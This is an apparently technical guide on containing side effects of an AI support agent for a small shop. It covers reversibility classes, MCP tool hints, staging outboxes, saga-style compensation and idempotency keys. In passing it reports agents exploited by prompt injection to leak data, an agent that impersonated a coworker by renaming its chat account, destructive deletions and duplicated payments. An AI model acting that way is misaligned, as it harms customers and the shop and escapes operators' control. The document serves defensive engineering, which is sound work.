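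| Compensable | A later action can offset the change at a known, limited cost | Issuing a small refund |
| Irreversible | No later action can restore or offset the change | Sending an email |

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. The shop must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever makes the change must already be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A log that shows the old value meets only the first condition, so it isn't enough to classify a change as "reversible".

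Their own scale runs from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). It adds R3 for changes that need a person, an outside process or open-ended effort to repair, including changes to access rights and credentials. They suggest that an agent act freely at R0, act and then notify someone at R1 (restorable), and ask or stay within an approved budget at R2 (compensable). The agent should ask every time at R3 and never act on its own at R4. These classes do not measure severity, because a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

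### Hard cases

Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has delayed deletions by 48 hours. A deletion can be reversed only until the delay ends, so classifying it as reversible or irreversible without recording the deadline would be misleading. The delay doesn't help if nobody notices the deletion in time, for example if the agent deletes a volume on Friday evening and nobody reads the records until Monday.

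Deleting the shop's copy of an email doesn't remove the customer's, and a correction can't make the customer forget the first message. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify any intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible. They are more lenient about incidental notifications. If changing a ticket triggers an automatic email, they classify the call by whether someone can restore the ticket. That would be too lenient for the shop if the email included text written by the agent.

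The shop can offset a mistaken charge by refunding it, but it can offset a mistaken refund only if the customer pays again, which a dishonest customer won't do. A refund is therefore compensable only if the shop accepts in advance that it may lose the money. The shop has accepted that risk for refunds that meet its automatic rule, but larger refunds should count as irreversible.

**A read can disclose data.** An agent might check a parcel's progress by sending the customer's name and address to a courier's website. This changes nothing in the shop's systems, but it is irreversible if the shop had not already shared that data with the courier. The call would still look like a harmless read, judging by the tool's name and the request method. *Cordon* (2026) also points out that the final call alone may not reveal where a message's contents came from.

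Many small changes can be hard to undo later, even if each was reversible when the agent made it. Suppose the agent reformats 3,000 customer addresses and saves each old one. Over the next week, some customers correct their addresses, and the warehouse ships parcels to other addresses on the list. Restoring the old values would erase the corrections and would not bring back the parcels. The original addresses could also be lost if the tool keeps only one earlier version and the agent edits each record twice.

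*Revisable by Design* (2026) rates a task by the share of its available actions that are read-only or exactly reversible. The address task could score 100% on that measure and still be impossible to undo. The shop should therefore classify the whole task as well as each call, for example by requiring approval once a session has changed more than 20 customer records.

### Labels from the tool's author

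The author of a tool is the obvious person to say what it does. MCP lets authors attach four hints, each true or false:

| Hint | What it indicates when true | Assumed value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
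| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True |

These hints can be wrong or deliberately false. A post by the standard's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) warns that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it. Clients must distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server, and the maintainers advise using network controls or sandboxes to enforce guarantees. Model Context Protocol's documentation page *Class ToolAnnotations* goes further and tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server.

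*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found no hints on 26.0% of the tools in its census. Developers had set the destructive hint on 65.8%, but that hint means nothing for a read-only tool, so it was informative for only 12.9%. A client that relies on a wrong or missing hint also can't expect the server to catch the mistake. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that roughly 90% of destructive tools on MCP servers have no server-side confirmation step.

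Even accurate hints omit much of what the shop needs. They describe a whole tool, although one database tool may both read and delete, and they cannot record a reversal method or a deadline. The July 2026 revision of the standard did not change them, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) proposes a slightly richer declaration, in which the tool's author marks it as pure calculation, read, write or destructive and states which data it touches. An accompanying rule requires the agent to read data before changing it, which would also supply the earlier state for the effect record. The scheme still depends on the tool author's honesty and care.

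### A registry with rules for arguments

Waghmare and Sufi label tools in a registry instead of relying on the author to do it. The registry covers 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Each tool starts with the class of its broadest possible effect, and rules can lower the class for particular arguments, such as a request to preview a file edit. Starting a database query with `SELECT`, the usual command for reading, is not enough to lower its class, because the query can call a function that changes data. The registry lists 333 tools as having no effect and 115 of the other 203 as irreversible.

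Of the registry's labels, 481 could be compared with MCP's hints, translated into the same five classes, and 118 differed. The hints gave a higher class in 85 cases and a lower one in 33. For 20 tools, using the hints would have let a call run without the approval that the registry's label required. For 41, using the hints would have required approval when the registry's label did not.

However, the registry is not a reliable answer key. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry's. Sufi's rating was higher in 67 of the other 73 cases, so the registry may be too lenient.

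They also replayed 2,158 recorded runs, without running any agent again, and counted the calls at which each policy would have required approval. The runs came from two benchmarks, one of them on prompt injection, and all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action.

| Policy | Attack actions it would have stopped for approval | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
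|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Distinguish only reads from writes | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The session guard uses the registry's classes and tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats a call that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list. All 11 additional attacks depended on treating web retrieval as a way to send data out. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reads, the number fell back to 18. The result supports classifying reads that disclose data as irreversible, but it comes from one older model and a small, selected group of attacks.

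The guard would also have interrupted people often. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without an approval request. The shop would therefore need approved budgets for its routine calls.

Waghmare and Sufi then tested some labels by undoing the changes. The registry labels a Git commit as restorable, and the documented undo worked for ordinary commits, but during a merge it lost the markers Git uses to track the merge. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created returned the database to its earlier state, but also deleted a row someone had added since. Restoring a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A label is therefore reliable only under specific conditions, which belong in the record's reversal field.

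### Graded scores in POLAR

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed classes with a score from 0 to 1. Before a call that would change something, the program searches for a sequence of tools that could undo the change. A person describes in advance how to reverse each tool's changes and gives each description a confidence weight.

| How the change could be undone | Score of that step |
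|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | Confidence |
| It is reversible while a stated condition holds | Confidence if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool offsets it at some loss | Confidence × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It has an outside effect, such as a sent message | 0 |

A compensating step with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10%, for example, scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. One irreversible step is therefore enough to block a call. But small losses do not add up across steps, so a sequence of a hundred steps that each score 0.855 would also pass.

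Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, business and safety method. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but retail scores mostly fell, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213. In that case, POLAR blocked returns of delivered orders 150 times because it treated them as outside effects. The customers may have wanted those returns, and the shop's support agent would face the same problem with refunds.

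The airline gains may not come from the scoring. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues kept only exact reversals. None of the airline's tools has one, so the program refused almost every change. The gain was 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system, so the experiments give no evidence that the scores work better than blanket refusal. They also measure how many tasks were completed rather than how much harm was prevented.

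### Analysis of the tool's code

Code analysis can reveal effects that a tool's author has not declared. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool whose description says that it writes text to a file, but whose code also sends the tool's name and the size of the text to a metrics service. The paper's analysis program examines every path through the code and summarizes its effects, in this case writing to the file system and to the network. The client can then refuse the tool when the agent is working with sensitive data.

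Code analysis alone is too restrictive because it can't determine which file a future call will access. Adam and colleagues therefore ask developers to wrap each effect in a small sandbox that checks the actual file or destination during the call. The analysis confirms that every effect has a wrapper. They tested three scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version. Using analysis and sandboxes together allowed all three harmless versions and blocked all three harmful ones. Analysis alone blocked the harmful versions and one harmless version.

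Three scenarios are very little evidence. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust and cannot follow an effect into a database, a shell command or a web service. It could find a hidden metrics call in the shop's helpdesk tool, but for the refund tool it would report only that the code contacts Stripe, not whether anyone can reverse what Stripe does next. Simpler scans can miss even more. In the 40 code repositories that *When Neither Side Confirms* checked by hand, its automatic extractor flagged only 54 of 319 destructive tools.

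### Wrong labels and unknown tools

If a label is too high, the customer with the broken lamp has to wait for staff approval, and staff who approve too many harmless requests stop reading them. These problems recur, but people notice them and can correct the label. If a label is too low, the agent makes a permanent change without asking, and the shop may discover the mistake only when its planned reversal fails. An unknown tool should therefore count as irreversible and able to send data outside. Waghmare and Sufi default to R4, and MCP's defaults are similarly cautious, though its maintainers note that clients vary in how strictly they apply them.

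The shop has few tools, so it can block each new one until someone has classified it, which avoids a stream of approval requests. That person can use the hints and code analysis to find reasons to raise the class. Before lowering it, they should try reversing the call in a test account, including a case where someone else has changed the same object since the call. A saved copy justifies a lower class only for the object it covers, and only if the proxy confirms before each call that the copy exists.

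| Call | Class | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Read-only | The tool sends data to an outside service |
| Ask a courier's site about a parcel | Irreversible if the request contains data the courier doesn't already have | The request contains only the courier's own parcel number |
| Edit a customer's notes | Reversible | No saved copy, a later edit by someone else, or more than 20 records in one session |
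| Refund within the automatic limits | Compensable | The refund exceeds a limit |
| Send an email | Irreversible | Nothing, once the message has left |
| Use a newly added tool | Irreversible, and blocked | Someone tests and classifies it |

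## Delaying, reversing and compensating for side effects

Besides classifying changes by whether they can be reversed, the shop needs a program that can hold a change back, restore the earlier state or offset the change later. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described an early program of this kind for language models. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an agent's action than to check the proposed code beforehand. Checking afterwards is safe only if the person can undo the action or the worst possible outcome is tolerable. GoEX therefore combines an undo function with limits on what the agent can reach ("damage confinement").

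When an agent calls a web service, GoEX looks in a table for a call that reverses it. If the table has no entry, a language model writes the reverse call, and GoEX records whether the reverse call worked. This record is meant to keep the model from being wrong about the same call twice. Because a single mistake can be enough to lose data, developers can also fill in the table themselves.

For databases, GoEX lets the user choose between a reverse command written by the model and a transaction that stays open until the user accepts the changes. The open transaction guarantees that the changes can be undone, but it may make other users wait. GoEX tests a model-written reverse command in a container by applying the action and then its reversal to a small imitation of the database. The model also helps create this test, so the same misunderstanding could make both the command and the test wrong.

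Patil and colleagues suggest saving a copy of an email before deleting it, so that their program, GoEX, could undo the deletion. GoEX cannot recall an email it has sent, so for such actions it relies on damage confinement, for example by letting the agent read mail but not send it. They do not report how often GoEX's reversals succeed.

Later systems check a whole task before releasing its effects, or run compensating actions after a failure, but such work is still rare. Of the 435 works in the survey *Always-On Agents*, 27 have a rollback mechanism, and some of those only restore an agent's memory or undo a half-finished workflow. Reversing an effect on an outside service, which matters most to the shop, is rarer still. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it took. The survey mainly covers agents that keep information between sessions,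 so its count does not describe all agent software. But the survey included a specific search for work on rollback, which makes the low number harder to dismiss.

The shop can use four techniques, each with its own requirements:

| Technique | What happens to the change | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot or shadow copy | A program restores an earlier copy, or discards the copy the agent worked on | A copy of everything the agent can change |
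| Staging | The change waits until the whole task has passed a check | An action that can wait, with a result the agent does not need yet |
| Delayed deletion | The service hides the data now and erases it later | A service that offers the delay, and someone who notices in time |
| Compensating action | The change takes effect at once, and a later action offsets it if necessary | A known offsetting action, the details needed to run it, and permission |

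### Snapshots and shadow copies

A program takes a snapshot by copying files or records before the agent starts, and restores the copy if the work goes wrong. With a shadow copy, the agent works on a duplicate and the originals change only after a check, so other programs never read unfinished work. The agent's later steps must also read from the duplicate, or the data they read won't include its earlier changes.

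Either method can fail if the copy is incomplete. *Cordon* describes a research prototype that uses shadow copies, and compares it with Git commands in 15 trials based on five scripted failures:

| Method | Median time to undo | Median number of differences left | Trials in which work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
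| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands left behind files that Git was not tracking. The clean command removed them, but Git still could not restore some changed file permissions. Cordon's 4-millisecond figure understates the time it takes, because Cordon does most of its work before anything fails. Including the failed step and the check that work could resume, Cordon took 179 milliseconds and the Git methods took 100 to 111. Operators would be more likely to notice 73 stray changes than a difference of less than 80 milliseconds.

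Restoring the agent may also leave the cause of the failure in place. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker where some code was. It renamed its chat account to the coworker's name, sent the question to somebody else, and waited for 81 turns. Resetting the agent would not have changed the account's name back, because the chat server stored the name. Restoring a snapshot of the support agent's sandbox would likewise not undo its refunds or its changes to customer records. To restore a customer record, the shop needs the earlier values saved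 in its effect records.

### Staging and Cordon's outbox

Staging means holding an outward action back until the whole task has been checked. If the support agent asks to send an email, the email tool replies that the message is waiting, and the agent carries on. Staging a refund is harder because Stripe creates the refund ID only when it carries out the request, so the agent can't quote the ID in a staged email. A program outside the sandbox can insert it before the email goes out.

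*Cordon* combines staging with shadow copies. In its main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an API key, summarises them, writes a repair note and prepares a message for the staff chat. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the message might reveal the key. Cordon handles the task as follows:

1. It intercepts each tool call after the model has chosen the arguments but before the tool runs, and assigns the call to the current task. If a tool cannot describe what it will change, Cordon rejects the call or records that it went outside Cordon's control.

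2. It makes local changes, such as the repair note, in a shadow copy. The agent can read the note, but the real files stay as they were.

3. It puts outward actions, such as the chat message, in an outbox. Each entry contains the destination, the content, the approval status and an identifier that helps prevent duplicate sending.

4. It records which results led to which later ones. The logs led to the summary, and the summary led to the message, so Cordon can trace the message back to the key even if the summary reworded the text.

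5. It validates the task as a whole. The rules forbid sending anything derived from a secret to an unauthorised destination, or making a sensitive change because of untrusted text. A person's approval covers one action, one destination and a limited time.

6. If the task passes, it writes a list of the approved changes, applies the local ones and releases the outbox. If the task fails, it discards the shadow copy and cancels the waiting actions.

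Cordon also uses the list in step 6 to recover from a crash. If the saved changes still match the list, Cordon can finish applying them. Otherwise, it rolls them back. If a command may have run only partly, Cordon leaves the decision to a person.

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 tasks designed to end in a harmful action, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action every time. Methods based on existing defences, such as output filters and rules for individual tool calls, stopped 14 in time, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The test favours Cordon, because the researchers wrote the tasks around dangers that may become visible only over several steps. They also paired each task with only one kind of existing defence, so the test did not measure how well several defences would work together.

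On two standard benchmarks of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it. In the 45 risky tasks, approving every request raised the average time by about 23%, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. Those approvals must have arrived within seconds, so a shop whose staff take an hour to answer would have much longer delays.

*Cordon* limits its guarantees to effects that pass through its own controls. The shop could put an outbox in its proxy, which the agent's refund requests already go through. But staging a refund there only allows time for a check and does not improve the check. The outbox would still release the unjustified refund for the $45 kettle unless the rules required evidence of a fault.

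### Deletion after a delay

With delayed deletion, a service marks data as deleted, hides it, and tells the owner when it will be permanently deleted. Until then, the owner can cancel the deletion and have the data restored. Railway now waits 48 hours before permanently deleting data. Before it introduced this delay, PocketOS got its database back only after Railway's chief executive stepped in.

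A delay before permanent deletion protects data only if the agent cannot shorten it. If the same credential can delete a file and empty the recycle bin, a confused agent may do both. Notice of the pending deletion should also go to a person through a channel the agent cannot read or change. A delayed deletion can still interrupt a business even if nothing is lost, because the data may disappear from view immediately.

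When a service offers no delay, the shop can build one into its own tool. The support agent's database account would have no permission to delete records. The tool would set a deletion date and hide the record from ordinary searches, and a separate program would delete it a week later. For an outside mailbox, the tool could save a copy before deleting a message, as Patil and colleagues suggest. Either way, the shop keeps personal data for longer, so it must make sure the data is eventually deleted permanently, especially when the customer has asked for it.

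### Compensating actions in reverse order

A database can often undo a group of changes by treating them as one transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. This works badly for long tasks because other users may have to wait until the transaction ends. It is also rarely possible across companies, since an airline will not keep a transaction open while it waits for a hotel to respond. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed an alternative called the saga, which splits a long transaction into short ones that each take effect immediately and pairs each with a compensating action.

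Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this pattern to language models. If the steps are T1, T2, T3 and so on, and their compensations are C1, C2, C3 and so on, a failure at step *j* triggers the earlier compensations in reverse:

```
T1, T2, ..., T(j-1), Tj fails, C(j-1), ..., C2, C1
```

The reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. In Chang and Geng's example, an agent has to book a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the program cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight. The traveller may still owe cancellation fees, so the final state is acceptable but not necessarily the same as the original.

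A saga assumes that each step happens either completely or not at all. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that three recovery methods failed when a fault occurred partway through a step that made several changes. The program must also save the information each compensation will need, such as confirmation numbers, prices and cancellation deadlines.

The support agent's refund for the broken lamp has three steps:

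| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Mark the customer's record "refund pending" | C1: restore the earlier status |
| T2 | Refund $10 | C2: ask the customer to pay $10 again |
| T3 | Email the customer to confirm the refund | None |

The agent sends the email last because it can't be unsent. If the agent sent it first and Stripe then refused the refund, the customer would have a written promise of a refund they wouldn't get. The agent updates the record before issuing the refund because restoring a status is easier than recovering money. More generally, the agent should start with the changes that are easiest to reverse, unless one step needs the result of another.

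If the second step fails because Stripe rejects the charge ID, the program runs C1 and adds a note about the rejection for staff. No money has moved, and the customer has received no false confirmation. If the request times out instead, the program must wait before running C1, because the refund may have gone through.

If the third step fails because the email address no longer works, a strict saga would run C2 and C1, asking the customer to return a justified refund. Once Stripe has confirmed the refund, the program should instead only move forward, by trying another way to reach the customer or passing the ticket to staff.

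Longer tasks are more fragile because every compensation has to work. If a task needs ten, and each succeeds 98% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is

```
0.98^10 = 0.817, or about 82%
```

Nearly one rollback in five would be incomplete. For 98% of rollbacks to be complete, each compensation would need to succeed about 99.8% of the time. Real failures may not be independent. If one outage blocks every request to a service, complete rollbacks may be more common than 82%, but the incomplete ones will leave more changes in place. The shop should therefore keep tasks short and send any failed compensation to a person.

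### Who writes the compensating action

Three systems for language-model agents take different approaches:

| System | Source of the compensating action | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model, while it builds the workflow | A failed step or check |
| STRATUS | An undo agent, using saved states and a stack of past actions | A score for the severity of the problem |
| Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) | The developer, then the tool's description, then a language model | An error that retries and alternatives do not solve |

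SagaLLM requires the least from the developer, but a model that misunderstands a tool may also choose the wrong way to reverse its effects. Chang and Geng tested the system in March 2025 on four planning puzzles about a family dinner and a wedding. In one puzzle, an alert at 1 p.m. reported that an accident had tripled travel times to and from an airport. DeepSeek R1 made a new plan that sent a driver from the wedding venue to the airport, although the driver had already reached the airport. Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM kept the earlier events in its record and handled the alert correctly.

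The tests give no overall success rate, and the models are now old. The puzzles involved no real flight or hotel bookings, and "compensation" meant revising a schedule, which is much easier than getting a hotel to cancel a booking. The results therefore support keeping a record of past actions outside the model's context, but provide little evidence about whether model-written compensations work.

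STRATUS repairs faults in cloud systems. According to Kang and colleagues, it saves a checkpoint before each limited set of repairs, keeps a stack of its actions, and uses the severity score to decide whether to keep or reverse the repairs. This suits work whose success a program can measure. The shop has no comparable score for whether a refund was deserved. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research, lists rollback in STRATUS among several practices supported mainly by evidence from code repositories and testbeds. It found only one study with production evidence about agent applications.

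*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) keeps recovery outside the agent's reasoning as far as possible. Its program logs every tool call before running it. After an error, the program retries if the fault looks temporary, then queries a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes through the log in reverse, finds a compensating action for each completed call and fills in the details from the saved inputs and results. It then reports its actions to the agent.

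The developer can specify the compensations in the agent's code. A tool's author can also add an `x-compensation-tool` field to the tool's MCP description. For example, the field for `book_flight` would contain `cancel_flight`. This supplies the reversal method that MCP's standard hints lack, although the shop must still decide whether to trust the author. RAC queries a model only if it finds neither the developer's compensations nor this field.

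Perera and colleagues added three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention, and ran each three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the first two need cancelling | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

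The flight task is the clearest test of compensation, and RAC failed it once. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed it all three times. But the ordinary agent handled the permanent breakdown in all three runs with the stronger model, so part of RAC's advantage there came from using a weaker one. RAC mostly relied on a model to find the compensations, so these tests do not show how well it would do with compensations that a developer had written and checked.

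SagaLLM's scores also come from a modified version, because the original code failed when Perera and colleagues ran it and Chang and Geng did not reply to them. In an extra run on the permanent breakdown, without limits, SagaLLM replanned ten times, used 5 million tokens and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. Against a real service, that could mean thousands of unwanted cancellations, so an operator should cap compensations as well as ordinary actions.

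Perera and colleagues report that RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better than model-based recovery in speed and token use on complex problems. On a set of telecoms support tasks, however, RAC was slower and used more tokens than SagaLLM, with almost the same success rate. RAC took 58 seconds and 176,000 tokens, while SagaLLM took 32 seconds and 100,000 tokens.

Two of RAC's rules would be risky for the shop. If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, so a rollback could skip the confirmation email and still appear complete. RAC also rolls back everything after an error it cannot solve, so a permanent email failure could lead it to reverse a justified refund. In the published algorithm, a rollback stops at the first compensation that fails, so any earlier steps are not reversed.

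SagaLLM, RAC and Cordon were tested on benchmark tasks, not on live bookings or payments. Real services charge fees, change their rules and sometimes refuse to cancel. The shop has only a few tools that change anything, so a developer should write each compensation and test it in the service's test account. A model can draft one, but it should not invent a reversal during an incident.

### What the shop still cannot undo

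No technique can retrieve data that somebody has already read. If the agent emails one customer's address to another customer, restoring the database doesn't undo the disclosure. The shop can ask the recipient to delete the message but can't confirm that they did. Staging could have stopped the email before it was sent. Once it has been sent, the shop can only limit the harm, for example by warning the affected customer and replacing any password in the message.

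Other people may also build on a change before anyone reverses it, as customers and the warehouse did with the 3,000 reformatted addresses. SagaLLM keeps a graph of the dependencies between operations to find later steps that also need compensation. But such a graph covers only the operations the program has recorded, so it might miss the parcels the warehouse had shipped.

Agents working at the same time can interfere with one another in a similar way. If one copy of the support agent restores a customer's old notes, it deletes anything a second copy has added since. The record tool can prevent this by updating the record's version number with every edit and restoring the old notes only if the number has not changed since the first copy's edit. If it has changed, a person should combine the edits. Locking the record for the whole task would also work, but a refund waiting an hour for approval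 would block every other change to that customer's record.

Some services offer no way to reverse a call. Before connecting the agent to one, the shop should decide whether it can accept the worst result of a single call. If it can't, it should stage the call and require approval, or not give the agent access.

After an incident, the duty person revokes the agent's refund key and blocks the database account that makes changes, but compensating for the side effects may require the same access. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, treats any compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. The shop should not keep the old credentials active for the agent to clean up after itself, because a manipulated agent would then control the repair.

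The shop can prepare a recovery identity with its own credentials, stored where the agent and its proxy rules cannot use them. This identity could restore a saved field, cancel a waiting email or release a reservation, but not issue new refunds. It would stay disabled until staff activated it for a specific incident. It would also need a new grant of authority, since the services should now reject anything that relies on the agent's old one. The effect records supply the old values and receipts, and staff should start with the compensations whose deadlines are closest. The shop should regularly test the recovery identity in a test account to catch problems such as an expired key before an incident.

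The shop can reduce the delay from staging by staging only the actions that need it. The agent can edit notes immediately because the record tool has saved the old ones. A $10 refund can leave the outbox as soon as the automatic checks pass, and the email can follow when Stripe returns the refund ID. Only unusual refunds need to wait for staff. Until the staff decide, the agent should tell the customer that the request is under review, not that the money is on its way.

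Each waiting action also needs a time limit. If nobody approves a refund within, say, four hours, the outbox should cancel it and alert a manager, because releasing it automatically would bypass the approval requirement. The proxy should recheck the order before releasing an approved refund.

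## Retrying and restoring an agent without repeating its actions

Suppose the support agent crashes after Stripe has refunded $10 for the broken lamp but before the confirmation email goes out. The refund was justified, so the shop doesn't need to reverse it. The shop only has to restart the agent and let it finish, but the restarted agent may request the refund again.

### What a checkpoint restores

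A checkpoint is a saved state that an operator or the harness can return an agent to after a failure. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies checkpoint systems by what they save. LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent's messages and progress. Hermes and Cline save project files, and E2B saves a whole sandbox, including running programs. None of these checkpoints includes Stripe's records or the customer's inbox.

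If the last checkpoint was saved before the refund, the restored agent has no record of issuing it. Stripe won't refund more than the customer paid, so a second request for the full $10 would fail. The agent might then tell the customer that the refund was impossible. If the lamp had been part of a $40 order, the second request could succeed and the customer would get $20.

Changing when the harness saves the checkpoint does not solve this. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and interrupted each one between the action and the checkpoint. Recovery failed in 90 cases when the action came first, typically because the agent repeated it, and in 93 when the checkpoint came first, because it recorded an action that had never happened. The interruptions were deliberate, so these figures don't measure how often recovery fails in ordinary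 use.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier that a program sends with a request so that the service carries out the request only once, even if the program sends it again. If Stripe receives the same key again, it returns the original result, or an error if the request details have changed.

Idempotency keys matter most after a timeout, when the caller can't tell whether the request failed, succeeded without a reply, or is still on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services with these faults. When the action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models usually checked the service before retrying, and repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, the same check showed no sign of the action, and they repeated it in 56% of runs.

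Li also proves that checking alone cannot always work. An agent that finds no refund sees the same evidence whether the request has failed or will arrive later. If it always retries, a long enough delay will produce two refunds. Waiting solves this only when the delay has a known limit. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking gave the right result in 84% of runs. Having a program attach keys automatically gave the right result in 94%, and those runs averaged 1.5 simulated minutes instead of 50.

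The remaining errors came from missing or changed keys. Agents reused the original key in 432 retries, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 retries the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those retries produced duplicates. The model generated a new key for two retries, and both produced duplicates. When a software library retried automatically without keys, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

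Some services can recognise a repeated request without a key. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes an incident on 1 May 2026 in which a request started a job, but a proxy returned an error to the sender, which repeated the request eight seconds later. The developers added a cache that returns the original response when an identical request arrives within 30 seconds. This works when the sender resends exactly the same data, which an agent may not do.

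### How a $500 transfer becomes $1,000

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from March 2026 in which a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number and the bank completes the transfer. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and a malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent tries again with a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a new transfer and Bob receives $1,000 in total. Both payments look legitimate in the bank's records.

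The bank's protection depends on the caller repeating its request exactly. An ordinary program can do that, but a language model writes the request again each time it retries. Even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, small rounding differences in the hardware can change the model's output.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. They also found reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks, including resent emails in CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n. None of the frameworks guaranteed that an action would happen only once and without fail. The experiment is small and the reports don't measure frequency, but the cause is clear enough that an operator shouldn't rely on the model to repeat a key.

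An agent can also duplicate actions without being restored. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that rewrote their code and continued after it had failed partway through, when some of its actions had already taken effect. Of 143 such cases with a clear outcome, 30 left lasting harm, and 20 of those involved duplicates. The other 10 involved deleted data or mistakes such as ordering the wrong product, which an idempotency key would not prevent. Most cases came from older or smaller models, so the rate may be lower for current ones.

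In a pilot with 17 of these cases, asking a small model to label its own actions made no clear difference to how often harm occurred. There was harm in six cases without labels and in five when a program enforced them. When the program reported that a label conflicted with completed work, the model used a new label. Li's agents rarely changed their keys, perhaps because most of the models were stronger. A restored agent has a further disadvantage because its context no longer contains keys created after the checkpoint.

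Trofimov and Novikov also considered calculating the key from the content of the request. Such a key would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases, depending on how strictly the program compared the details. But an identical request is sometimes necessary, and the key would also have matched necessary actions in 30 cases, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it.

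### Single-use tokens that reappear

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a credential that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager issues a single-use token to approve one deletion. The agent uses it, and someone then restores a checkpoint from just before the deletion. The agent now has the token again but doesn't remember using it.

A service that checks only the token's signature will accept the token again, because the signature is still valid, but a service that records each use will refuse it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, both reuse attempts succeeded when the service kept no record, and every attempt failed when it kept one.

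The record of use must also survive the restore. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after an administrator restored a saved copy of the database. For the support agent, the proxy should record that it has used a manager's approval for an exceptional refund, and restoring the agent should not also restore an older copy of that record.

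### Creating and storing the key outside the model

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a program that manages idempotency keys instead of leaving them to the model. Before each action, the program saves an entry with its own identifier and marks the action as in progress. It calculates the key from that identifier and the request, sends the request, and marks the entry complete when it has proof of the result. After a crash, it checks every unfinished entry with the service and records that the action happened, did not happen, or has an unknown outcome.

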